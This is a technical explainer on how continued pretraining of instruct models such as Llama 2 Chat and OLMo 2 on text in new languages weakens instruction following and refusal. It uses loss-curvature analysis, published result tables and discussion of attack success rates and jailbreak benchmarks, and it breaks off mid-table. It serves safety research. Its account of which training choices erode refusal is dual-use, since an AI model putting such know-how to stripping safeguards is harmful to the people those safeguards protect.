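# How continued pretraining on a new language weakens instruction following and refusal in instruct models

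## What post-training adds and how raw text can undo it

Continued pretraining means training an existing language model further on raw text. Developers use it to teach a model a language, such as Nepali or Amharic, that its original training data barely covered. They often start from an instruct model, which follows instructions, keeps to the format of a conversation and declines harmful requests. The new training can damage all three behaviors. As the model improves in the new language, it gets worse at doing what users ask, even in English. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns from new data.

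Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, documented the effect early, in models with one to seven billion parameters. They trained each model on five writing tasks in a row, and the reading-comprehension score of the largest, BLOOMZ-7.1B, fell from 48.8 to 33.1. They tested knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and social bias, but not refusal. Their new data still consisted of instructions with answers, whereas raw text has no instructions.

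### From base model to instruct model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until those probabilities fit a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with what looked like web page fragments about a governor, an executive order, a gambling law and a plant-breeding convention. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model built on the same base, answered in two sentences and stopped.

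Post-training accounts for the difference. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a recipe with three phases of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model selected prompts together with good answers.
- Preference tuning takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks such as math problems, and rewards it only when a check confirms the result.

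*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the same three phases to OLMo 2, a fully open model family. Models also learn to refuse during this process, from examples and preference judgments in which the good answer to a harmful request is to decline.

The conversations in this training follow a fixed layout, the chat template. Reserved tokens mark where each turn opens and closes, and a label identifies the speaker as the system, the user or the assistant. When people use the model, software puts their messages in the same template, and the marker that opens the assistant's turn cues the model to answer.

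Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, and post-training only teaches it which format to use when talking to users, so a small set of examples should be enough. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially but thinks the hypothesis is wrong overall, because reinforcement learning now also raises scores on hard reasoning tests. Both sides would expect a model to need little training to learn the format, and it may lose the format after little further training.

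### Why developers train on raw text

There are hardly any Burmese conversations on which to post-train a Burmese assistant. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) reports 472 hand-annotated Burmese instruction examples in the Aya Dataset, a multilingual collection, compared with 172,000 Burmese documents in the web corpus MADLAD-400. Machine translation can produce many more conversations, but training on them does not reliably improve models.

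A developer could also teach the language to the base model and add the chat behavior afterwards. But some companies publish only the instruct version, as Microsoft did with Phi-3 and Phi-4. The developer then has to continue pretraining the instruct model on whatever text exists in the language. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) used 200 million tokens per language in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*.

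The training minimizes the next-token loss:

L_new(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for all the weights, x is a document in the target language, xₜ is its t-th token, and E is the average over documents. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so two models that predict Nepali text equally well have the same loss, even if one refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other explains it. Training on L_new therefore does not directly encourage or discourage refusal, and any change in refusal is a side effect of weight changes that improve the prediction of Nepali.

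Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as continued pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives it as −E [log p_θ(y | x)], where x is a prompt and y the desired answer. When the answers include refusals, this loss rises if the model stops refusing. That protection comes from the training examples, which continued pretraining leaves out.

Continued pretraining normally leaves out the chat template as well. In both of their papers, Yamaguchi and colleagues remove it during training, because web text doesn't label who is speaking, and put it back for testing. The template's markers therefore never appear during training, but their entries in the output head can still drift. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that training lowers the scores of tokens missing from the new text.

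### How learning one thing raises the loss on another

Let L_old be the loss on the behavior worth keeping, for example the average of −log p over good answers and refusals to a set of English prompts, each in the chat template. Continued pretraining moves the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. For a small move, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the old loss:

L_old(θ + Δθ) − L_old(θ) ≈ g·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

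The vector g is the gradient of L_old, its slope in each weight. The matrix H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves. One small step on the new text is Δθ = −η g_new, where η is the learning rate and g_new is the gradient of L_new. The slope term then equals −η g·g_new. The tasks conflict when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, because their dot product is then negative and the old loss rises. The curvature term grows with the square of the distance moved, and it is never negative at a minimum of the old loss.

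An example with two weights shows how the terms trade off. Suppose g = (0.5, 0), and H has 8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the old behavior is sensitive to the first weight and barely sensitive to the second. Let the gradient of the new text be (−1, −2), which conflicts with g because their dot product is −0.5. Training on this text raises both weights, the second twice as fast. For comparison, the table includes a text with gradient (1, −2), which agrees with g, and a run with the first weight frozen.

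| Run | Δθ | Slope term | Curvature term | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, short | (0.1, 0.2) | +0.05 | +0.044 | +0.094 |
| Conflict, long | (0.5, 1.0) | +0.25 | +1.10 | +1.35 |
| Agreement, short | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.05 | +0.044 | −0.006 |
| Agreement, long | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.25 | +1.10 | +0.85 |
| Conflict, long, first weight frozen | (0, 1.0) | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Moving five times as far in the conflicting case does about fourteen times the damage. Agreement between the gradients helps a little at first, but the effect of curvature outweighs it as the move gets larger. Freezing the sensitive weight cuts the damage from 1.35 to 0.10. By the first-order estimate, it also keeps four fifths of the gain on the new text (2.0 of 2.5), because most of that gain came from changing the other weight. The weights in a real model may not separate this cleanly.

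Researchers usually drop the slope term. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) assume that the network has converged on the old task, so g is close to zero. They bound the forgetting by ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. They argue that a high learning rate on the old task tends to lead to flatter solutions, which lowers the bound, while a high learning rate on the new task moves the weights farther, which raises it. They also expect the bound to be loose, since a move in a space of very many dimensions will rarely line up with the direction of greatest curvature. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues instead that updates for a new task tend to fall on the directions where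 the old loss curves most, which would make forgetting worse.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approximation to language models, estimating forgetting as half the squared distance the weights move times the curvature along the fine-tuning path. The researchers pretrained small models with a method that seeks flat regions of the loss. After fine-tuning on code, the 60-million-parameter version had forgotten 80% less than an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well, which is consistent with the curvature term. However, they measured forgetting as the loss on ordinary pretraining text.

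There is reason to keep g in the formula for an instruct model. Post-training ends with preference tuning or reinforcement learning, which optimize something other than L_old, so the slope of L_old may not have vanished by then. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) shows how much this can matter in image networks with at most a few hundred thousand weights. When a network had learned the old task well, the old gradient was 2% to 7% the size of the new one. When a network reached only 78% accuracy, the old gradient was 94% the size of the new one in the setup where forgetting was slow. The slope term made up 57% of the estimated damage in that setup, compared with 25% to 35% in the well-trained networks. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for a seven-billion-weight model, but a behavior that post-training only partly taught should be vulnerable in the same way.

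The expansion is also accurate only near the starting weights. In Kwapong's setups with fast forgetting, the weights left that region within a few steps, and storing more detail about the curvature at the starting point did not fix the prediction. Training on two hundred million tokens of a new language probably moves the weights well outside it. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting a score.

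Text in a new language seems to be far from what a model has already learned. Han and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia-410M, a small open base model, on 40 million tokens of three kinds of text and measured how much its loss rose on text from other domains. The rise was 0.04 after math, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. The comparison is rough because each run used its own best learning rate and a slightly different set of test domains, but the more than fifteenfold gap between math and Korean is large enough to allow for that. The order was the same for Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model.

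### One cause of loss or two

Instruction following and refusal have separate losses, L_follow and L_refuse, each with its own gradient and curvature. The same directions in weight space might increase both losses, in which case any update that damages one behavior also damages the other. The directions might also differ, and then the damage to each behavior depends on how training on a particular language moves the weights.

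Instruction following and refusal may weaken for the same reason, since both are learned in post-training, which comes last and is small. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, took 2.8 million GPU hours of pretraining and 147,000 of reinforcement learning, though post-training's share has since grown. Ji and colleagues argue that this small size alone makes the behavior fragile. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data and derive that, under a small further disturbance, performance on each dataset degrades at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. Performance on alignment data therefore degrades fastest, because those datasets are orders of magnitude smaller. The proof idealizes training in sequence, since it treats all the datasets as if the model had learned them jointly and assumes a particular statistical distribution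 for them. Taken literally, it also predicts that refusal should fade faster than instruction following, because refusals are usually a minority of post-training examples.

Instruction following and refusal are also both tied to the chat template. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on grade-school math and then measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew a fully harmful answer. After training in a plain layout without chat markers, the rate in that same layout rose from 11.75% to 40.08%. When the test prompts included the chat markers, it rose only from 2.75% to 7.83%. Refusal in this model clearly depended on the template. The result also complicates the worry about removing the template in continued pretraining, because training without the template and then using it gave partial protection here.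 Still, the rate with the template nearly tripled, even though the training data was English arithmetic rather than text in a new language.

The strongest evidence that refusal and instruction following can be damaged separately comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). It compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that the difference was concentrated in the first few tokens of the output. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. If refusal depends on the opening words, a small shift in their probabilities could undo it while the model still follows instructions. A model might also keep its stock opening for harmful requests but lose track of a word limit halfway through an essay.

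Attempts to locate refusal in the weights have not settled the question. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran published methods for finding "safety regions" on ten different sets of harmful requests. They then measured overlap as the number of weights found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. For most models, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It dropped sharply when they removed weights that also mattered for harmless queries. With one method, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16 in Llama 2 7B Chat. Refusal therefore seems to depend largely on the same weights as other behaviors, which somewhat supports the shared-cause view. But two behaviors can use the same weights and still be sensitive to different combinations of changes in them.

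Research on fine-tuning is divided in a similar way. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning as ordinary catastrophic forgetting and applies the standard remedies. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that those remedies protect learned tasks, and that preserving alignment is a different problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another kind of explanation, which attributes the loss to the new data and their similarity to the alignment data.

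If learning a new language weakens instruction following and refusal through a shared cause, scores for both should fall together across languages, model families and lengths of training, and a repair aimed at the template should restore both. If the causes are separate, some runs should weaken only one, and some repairs should restore only one. A single run in which both scores fall is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a large enough change to the weights damages nearly everything. Runs in which only one score falls are more informative.

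### What the usual tests measure

To tell those cases apart, researchers need a separate score for each behavior, but language adaptation experiments usually report benchmarks that cover instruction following far better than refusal.

IFEval gives the model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Under strict scoring by prompt, one missed instruction fails the whole prompt, so the score is sensitive to small lapses. In AlpacaEval 2, another language model compares the tested model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. The score is how often the tested model wins, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench is also graded by a model, and it consists of two-turn conversations in which the second answer has to build on the first. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. It is included among the chat tests because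 Yamaguchi and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, present the worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation. A lower GSM8K score can come from weaker arithmetic or from trouble with the format.

None of these four measures refusal. A model that complied with every harmful request could get top marks on all of them.

ToxiGen and TruthfulQA are often classed as safety benchmarks, including in that same paper, which uses versions translated into the target languages. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without containing a slur, and evaluators use it to test whether a model recognizes or produces such language. TruthfulQA asks questions for which a popular misconception offers a tempting wrong answer. Both are useful, but neither measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a model could give polite, accurate instructions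 for making a nerve agent without lowering either score.

Refusal is measured by giving a model harmful requests and judging each reply, as in the attack success rate or the Tülu 3 safety suite, a set of English safety tests. These scores can mislead after continued pretraining, because a model may give a harmless reply without refusing. Lyu and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the judge gives the reply the highest of five grades for harm, so if a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with a paragraph of unrelated Nepali, the attack counts as a failure even though the model didn't refuse.

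## Llama 2 Chat after a billion tokens of Chinese

Developers who teach a chat model a new language usually train it on raw text and then do another round of post-training, which hides the effect of the raw text alone. In an early experiment, Li and Lee (2024) tested a model without that second step. Their paper, *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, describes training Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's seven-billion-parameter instruct model, on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from websites and news pages. The learning rate stayed at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and each update used about four million tokens, so the run took only about 250 updates.

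Li and Lee's experiment is still useful, although Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Yamaguchi and colleagues have since studied the same kind of loss in newer models. Li and Lee compared the scores of the base model, the instruct model and the retrained model in two languages, which shows how much of post-training's effect survived.

### Chinese prompts and English prompts

Li and Lee tested the form of the output by prompting the models with 2,000 sentences from TED talks, in English and in Chinese. They recorded the language of each reply and measured repetition as the share of four-token sequences, in the prompt and reply together, that repeated an earlier one. To test toxicity, they prompted the models with ToxiGen's statements about minority groups and labeled the replies with a classifier. The classifier works only on English, so they machine-translated the replies first. They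 used the chat template to prompt the instruct and retrained models.

The last column of the table shows how much of the difference between the base and instruct models remained after the Chinese training.

| Measure | Base model | Instruct model | After Chinese text | Post-training effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in Chinese, Chinese prompts | 79.45% | 0.95% | 83.50% | none |
| Repetition, Chinese prompts | 0.796 | 0.103 | 0.552 | 35% |
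| Repetition, English prompts | 0.843 | 0.080 | 0.137 | 93% |
| Toxicity, Chinese prompts | 24.80% | 0.22% | 5.74% | 78% |
| Toxicity, English prompts | 20.30% | 0.03% | 0.05% | over 99% |
| TruthfulQA, Chinese | 45.9 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 | 21% |

Toxicity with Chinese prompts rose 26-fold, yet the retrained model was still much closer to the instruct model than to the base model. However, the 78% applies only to this version of this test. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's own report, gives similar English figures, 21.25% for the base model and effectively zero for the instruct model. But the older LLaMA 7B scored 23.0% on ToxiGen in Meta's report and 85.4% in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023). *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) used a different test and found 9.2% for the Llama 2 base model and 6.3% for the instruct model, a much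 smaller reduction for retraining to undo.

With English prompts, toxicity stayed near zero, although the model could have become more inclined to write something toxic without yet doing so. The English TruthfulQA score lost about four fifths of what post-training had added. Li and Lee used a version that measures the share of probability the model gives to true answers rather than false ones. The model doesn't write anything in this test, so the English loss can't come from answering in a different language.

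The model retained its knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 46.6 to 49.1. Its scores on ARC and HellaSwag, English tests of science and common sense, fell by 1.6 and 1.0 points. Li and Lee write that nearly all their retrained models beat the original on these two tests, but their table shows the reverse. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists the experiment as showing that continued pretraining degrades capabilities as well as alignment, but these scores give little support to the claim about capabilities.

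A model can also drift back toward its base version without learning a new language. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 base models on instructions, then trained them briefly on ordinary English web text at the same learning rate that Li and Lee used. The models came to predict web text as well as the base model did, and their MMLU scores rose. After light instruction tuning, the restored models did better than the base model. Knowledge scores are therefore a poor way to detect this drift. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that compliance with harmful requests varied widely among fine-tuned models whose general ability had barely changed.

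### Repetition as a symptom

Li and Lee print some of the replies. When asked in Chinese how climate change affects ecosystems, the original model answered in English with a numbered list. The retrained model wrote in Chinese that the effects fell into the following areas, added "1.", and then repeated the introductory sentence over and over without naming an effect. When asked in English to compare Java and Python, the retrained model still produced a numbered list, though it wrongly attributed Java's automatic memory management to static typing, an unrelated feature.

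The training text doesn't explain the loops. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) links repetitive output to repetitive training data, but Li and Lee's corpus had a repetition score of only 0.141. The contrast is starker for sequences of twenty tokens, where the corpus scored 0.025 and the model's output with Chinese prompts scored 0.422.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) offer a better explanation in *From Loops to Oops*. When they asked models for more facts than the models could correctly supply, weaker models repeated themselves, while stronger ones made facts up. Instruct models repeated less than their base versions and were more likely to end the answer. The retrained Llama may have lost some of that ability to stop, since web pages contain no marker that closes an assistant's turn. (Li and Lee did not try keeping chat markers in the training text.) It was also weak in Chinese, which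 by this account makes repetition more likely even if post-training is intact. The English scores suggest that weak Chinese matters more, because with English prompts the retrained model repeated itself only slightly more than the original did.

### Freezing layers and training small add-ons

Li and Lee then repeated the training with parts of the model frozen, hoping those parts held what the model had learned in post-training. In some runs, they froze either the first or last ten of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. In others, they froze either the attention part of every layer, which combines information from different tokens, or the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

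They also tried two methods that leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to a layer; here it adjusted only the query and value computations in attention. (IA)³ learns vectors that scale some of the model's internal signals. They ran both methods at the original learning rate and at ten times that rate. Researchers have since tested LoRA again on newer models. All results in the table are for Chinese prompts.

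| What the training could change | Share of weights | Answers in Chinese | Repetition | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, high rate | 0.06% | 90.85% | 0.621 | 7.97% |
| All but the first ten layers | 70% | 89.20% | 0.599 | 7.12% |
| Everything | 100% | 83.50% | 0.552 | 5.74% |
| All but the last ten layers | 70% | 76.25% | 0.524 | 4.69% |
| All but feed-forward | 36% | 63.80% | 0.443 | 3.31% |
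| Attention only | 32% | 61.95% | 0.441 | 3.27% |
| Feed-forward only | 64% | 58.60% | 0.409 | 3.39% |
| All but attention | 68% | 58.50% | 0.401 | 3.15% |
| LoRA, low rate | 0.06% | 28.85% | 0.244 | 0.79% |
| (IA)³, high rate | 0.01% | 4.05% | 0.143 | 0.11% |
| (IA)³, low rate | 0.01% | 1.10% | 0.109 | 0.17% |

The more a model answered in Chinese, the more it repeated itself, without exception. Toxicity rose with the share of Chinese almost as consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.96. No method produced a model that answered mostly in Chinese and was no more toxic than the original.

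The number of trainable weights hardly mattered. LoRA trained about four million weights, and at the high learning rate it did more damage than training all 6.7 billion. At the low rate, it left toxicity under 1%. Freezing the embedding matrix and output head also made little difference. Judging by the parameter counts, those two tables account for nearly all of the difference in trainable weights between "attention only" and "all but feed-forward", and between "feed-forward only" and "all but attention". The two runs in each pair came out almost the same.

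(IA)³ may appear to protect the model in the table only because it taught the model very little. Li and Lee tested knowledge of Chinese only with a translated multiple-choice exam, on which the original model scored 32.9 and every retrained model scored between 31.8 and 33.8. They did not report how well each model predicted Chinese text, so it is unclear whether (IA)³ preserved old behavior while the model learned or kept it from learning.

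English TruthfulQA scores don't track toxicity in Chinese. LoRA at the high learning rate gave the most toxic model in Chinese, but it scored 42.5 on English TruthfulQA, higher than full training (40.2) and every run with frozen parts (40.4 to 41.7). The drop in the English score therefore had at least partly different causes from the toxicity in Chinese.

### Whether switching language explains the damage

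The link between Chinese answers and toxicity has two possible explanations. Continued pretraining may have eroded what the model learned in post-training. Or it may have left the English behavior intact but made the model answer in Chinese, which post-training had barely covered.

The second explanation has good support. According to *Llama 2*, the testers who probed the model for harmful behavior wrote some prompts in other languages but targeted only its English output. The original instruct model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, so its toxicity score of 0.22% is almost no evidence of how it would have behaved in Chinese. After retraining, it wrote mostly in Chinese, and its English toxicity was unchanged.

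The language of the answer can also affect safety without further training. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave four commercial models harmful requests in English, along with a translated web page on the subject, and varied only the required reply language. The share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% when the models had to reply in English to 57.4% when they had to reply in the language of the page. Most of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi.

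A rough calculation from Li and Lee's tables suggests that switching to Chinese explains only part of the decline. The calculation assumes that a retrained model's English answers stayed as good as the original's, so that all the added repetition and toxicity came from its Chinese answers. In the nine runs that produced many Chinese answers, the implied repetition score for those answers stays between 0.59 and 0.67, so repetition looks like a property of this model's Chinese, whichever weights the training changed. The implied toxicity rate varies much more, from about 2% of Chinese answers for LoRA at the low learning rate, to 5% to 6% for the four runs with attention or feed-forward parts frozen, to 9% for LoRA at the high learning rate. On these figures, heavier training made the Chinese answers more toxic as well as more common.

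This calculation's weak point is that its language shares come from TED talk sentences and its toxicity scores from hateful statements. If the lightly trained LoRA model tended to object to hateful statements in English, it gave fewer Chinese answers on ToxiGen than the calculation assumes, and the true toxicity rate among those answers was higher than 2%. Li and Lee did not include a direct test, which would have been to tell the original model to answer in Chinese and score the result.

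Someone who writes in Chinese usually wants a Chinese answer, so the switch to Chinese is not damage in itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) treats replies in the wrong language as a failure, one common in Llama's instruct models. The switch also takes little training. *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual* (2024) reports that Mistral, another open model, tended to answer prompts in the target language in English, but wrote little or no English after a few hundred steps of continued pretraining. Li and Lee's whole run was about that long. A developer adding a language wants this change, but would have to make sure that safe behavior carries over.

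The switch to Chinese also affects how toxicity is measured. The classifier scored the original model's English answers directly, but after retraining it mostly scored machine translations from Chinese. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that translating text into English before classifying it beat the available alternatives in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar data. This method worked better where translation was good, but the paper did not test Chinese.

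Automatic scores can also exaggerate a real change. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions and used a safety classifier to check its answers to harmful requests. The share of Korean answers the classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. Three Korean readers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, also found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large. If Li and Lee's classifier exaggerated by the same proportion, the true rise in toxicity would be two to four points instead of five and a half.

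### Toxicity and refusal

Li and Lee did not test refusal, and it may not have held up as well as low toxicity did. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models to prefer non-toxic English text over toxic text, and toxicity fell in 17 languages, including Chinese. For the Llama 2 7B base model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts dropped from 55.5% to 21.4%. Li, Yong and Bach contrast this result with earlier studies in which training to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly from English, even to Chinese. Low toxicity may therefore have survived in Li and Lee's model because it transfers easily between languages, while refusal in Chinese may have been weak even before the Chinese pretraining.

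The loops would make refusal hard to measure in this model anyway, since a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. Nawal and colleagues audited harmless replies from four small open models answering in Chinese or Hindi and found that only 40.0% were real refusals. Another 51.5% either cited trouble with the language or were unusable.

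## OLMo 2 Instruct in Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo

Li and Lee trained one model on one language and did not test refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained two newer models on five languages each and tested them with both IFEval and the Tülu 3 safety suite. These scores let us check whether instruction following and refusal fall together across languages.

### Five languages and no new tokens

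The researchers started with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, partly because the model's training data are public. All five languages are very rare in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied over 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text.

| Language | Family | Script | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Latin | 43.8% |
| Nepali | Indo-European | Devanagari | 0.0521% |
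| Kyrgyz | Turkic | Cyrillic | 0.0103% |
| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | Ge'ez | 0.0032% |
| Hausa | Afro-Asiatic | Latin | 0.0032% |
| Igbo | Niger-Congo | Latin | 0.0007% |

Each run fine-tuned all the model's weights on 200 million tokens of web text in one language, with no English mixed in and no chat template. The tokenizer kept its original vocabulary, so the damage came from the text and not from new, poorly initialized embeddings.

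This study set out to show that a method called Source-Shielded Updates does less harm than full fine-tuning, which served only as a baseline. The researchers took their training settings from earlier work and did not search exhaustively for better ones, so a lower learning rate might have done less damage. Their main comparison covers 70 adapted models (seven methods × five languages × two sizes), so each language and size had only one full fine-tuning run. It is unknown how much a repeat run would change the scores.

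### Average losses in English

The table gives English scores before training and the average over the five languages afterwards. HumanEval tests the writing of short computer programs, and Belebele is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension.

| English test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.5 | 45.6 | 76.3 | 44.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32.6 | 10.4 | 37.2 | 14.5 |
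| GSM8K | 79.6 | 60.8 | 85.3 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval | 44.5 | 22.2 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Tülu 3 safety suite | 85.1 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 73.7 |
| Belebele | 88.0 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MMLU | 61.8 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 |

The larger model scored almost nine points higher than the smaller one on IFEval before continued pretraining, but slightly lower afterward. On AlpacaEval, both models' wins fell by more than 60%. Knowledge declined much less, as it had in Li and Lee's model.

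Because the scores have different ranges, counting failures gives a better comparison than score drops, which make the safety loss look relatively small. On MMLU, wrong answers rose by 10% in the 7B model and 5% in the 13B model. Failures on the safety suite rose by 36% and 47%, respectively. IFEval failures rose by 67% in the 7B model and more than doubled in the 13B model. By this measure, refusal declined less than instruction following but more than knowledge.

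A model that refuses much less provides another point of comparison for the safety loss. *Tulu 3* reports an overall safety score of 56.2 for Ministral 8B, which refused only 53.4% of one set of plainly harmful requests. The 7B OLMo model's score fell about a fifth of the way from its starting value to 56.2, and the 13B model's fell about a third of the way.

The contrast between knowledge and instruction following may come partly from the test format. MMLU and Belebele only require the model to pick an option, whereas the tests with the largest losses require it to write. The 13B model's score for summarizing English articles also fell from 24.5 to 15.7, although its reading comprehension hardly changed. But the safety suite also requires written replies, so the need to write can't by itself explain why IFEval scores fell so much further than safety scores.

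### Nepali and Igbo at opposite ends

Among the 7B models, training on Igbo lowered IFEval scores the most and safety scores the least, while training on Nepali lowered safety scores the most and IFEval scores the least. The middle row of this table is derived from the published averages.

| 7B model | IFEval | Safety suite |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| After Nepali | 52.0 | 77.0 |
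| After Kyrgyz, Amharic or Hausa (average) | 46.4 | 80.0 |
| After Igbo | 36.9 | 81.6 |

The Igbo model lost twice as many points on IFEval as the Nepali model did, but fewer than half as many on safety. Across all five languages, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.87, meaning that models with higher scores on one tended to have lower scores on the other. For the 13B models, it is 0.04, which is practically no correlation.

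Each correlation is based on only five points. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.99 to 0.05 for the 7B correlation and from −0.87 to 0.89 for the 13B one. The first interval just includes zero, and the second is compatible with almost any relationship. The intervals overlap so much that the two results don't contradict each other.

The 4.6-point difference in safety score between the Nepali and Igbo models still probably doesn't come from the choice of prompts. The sampling error of a safety score is about 0.7 points, based on a rough calculation from the numbers of prompts. Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because each language had only one run.

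The coding scores also suggest that the language affects what the model loses. Amharic and Hausa belong to the same family and are equally rare in Common Crawl, but Amharic has its own script and Hausa uses the Latin alphabet. After training on Amharic, the 7B model solved 26.8% of the HumanEval problems and the 13B model solved 45.1%. After training on Hausa, they solved 12.8% and 15.2%. Igbo, the other language in Latin script, had the second-lowest coding score at 7B and tied with Hausa for the lowest at 13B.

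One possible reason is that Hausa and Igbo text shares many tokens with English and program code, so training changes the model's predictions after those tokens. This could also explain why training on Igbo lowered IFEval scores so much. However, the Hausa models may simply have trained on more text. A tokenizer built mainly on English splits an unfamiliar script into more pieces, so 200 million tokens of Amharic probably contain less text than 200 million tokens of Hausa.

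### A tenth of the text, and a newer model

Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained the 7B model on only 20 million tokens of Igbo. The shorter run shows which losses come early.

| 7B model | Translation into Igbo | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 67.5 | 32.6 | 85.1 |
| 20 million tokens of Igbo | 30.9 | 64.5 | 17.1 | 83.5 |
| 200 million tokens of Igbo | 36.7 | 36.9 | not available separately | 81.6 |

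With a tenth of the text, the model showed 58% of the eventual gain in translation, 10% of the eventual loss on IFEval and 46% of the eventual loss on safety. This suggests that refusal started to weaken before the ability to follow checkable instructions. But the early safety loss is only 1.6 points, not far above the sampling error for a comparison of two models.

When the AlpacaEval score had fallen by almost half, the IFEval score had barely changed. Both tests are meant to measure instruction following, but a model can keep to a word limit and still write a worse answer than GPT-4's. Instruction following therefore involves more than one ability, and these abilities can weaken at different rates. A safety score might fall along with one of these test scores but not the other.

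Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a newer model released in November 2025, lost much less than the 7B OLMo 2 model. Its English scores fell by an average of 5.9% after training on Igbo, compared with 20.3% for OLMo 2 across all five languages. The cause of the difference is unclear, and data from one language cannot show how instruction following and refusal compare across languages. The result does suggest that losses in other models, even within the same family, may differ in size from those in OLMo 2.

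### What the safety score contains

Whether the split between Nepali and Igbo is evidence of separate causes depends partly on what the safety suite measures. The suite combines six tests, weighted equally regardless of how many prompts each has. Yamaguchi and colleagues report only the combined score, but *Tulu 3* lists the separate scores for its own 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of post-training.

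| Test | Prompts | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | 98.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts, 45% of them adversarial | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts using 13 kinds of jailbreak | 95.8 | 85.5 |
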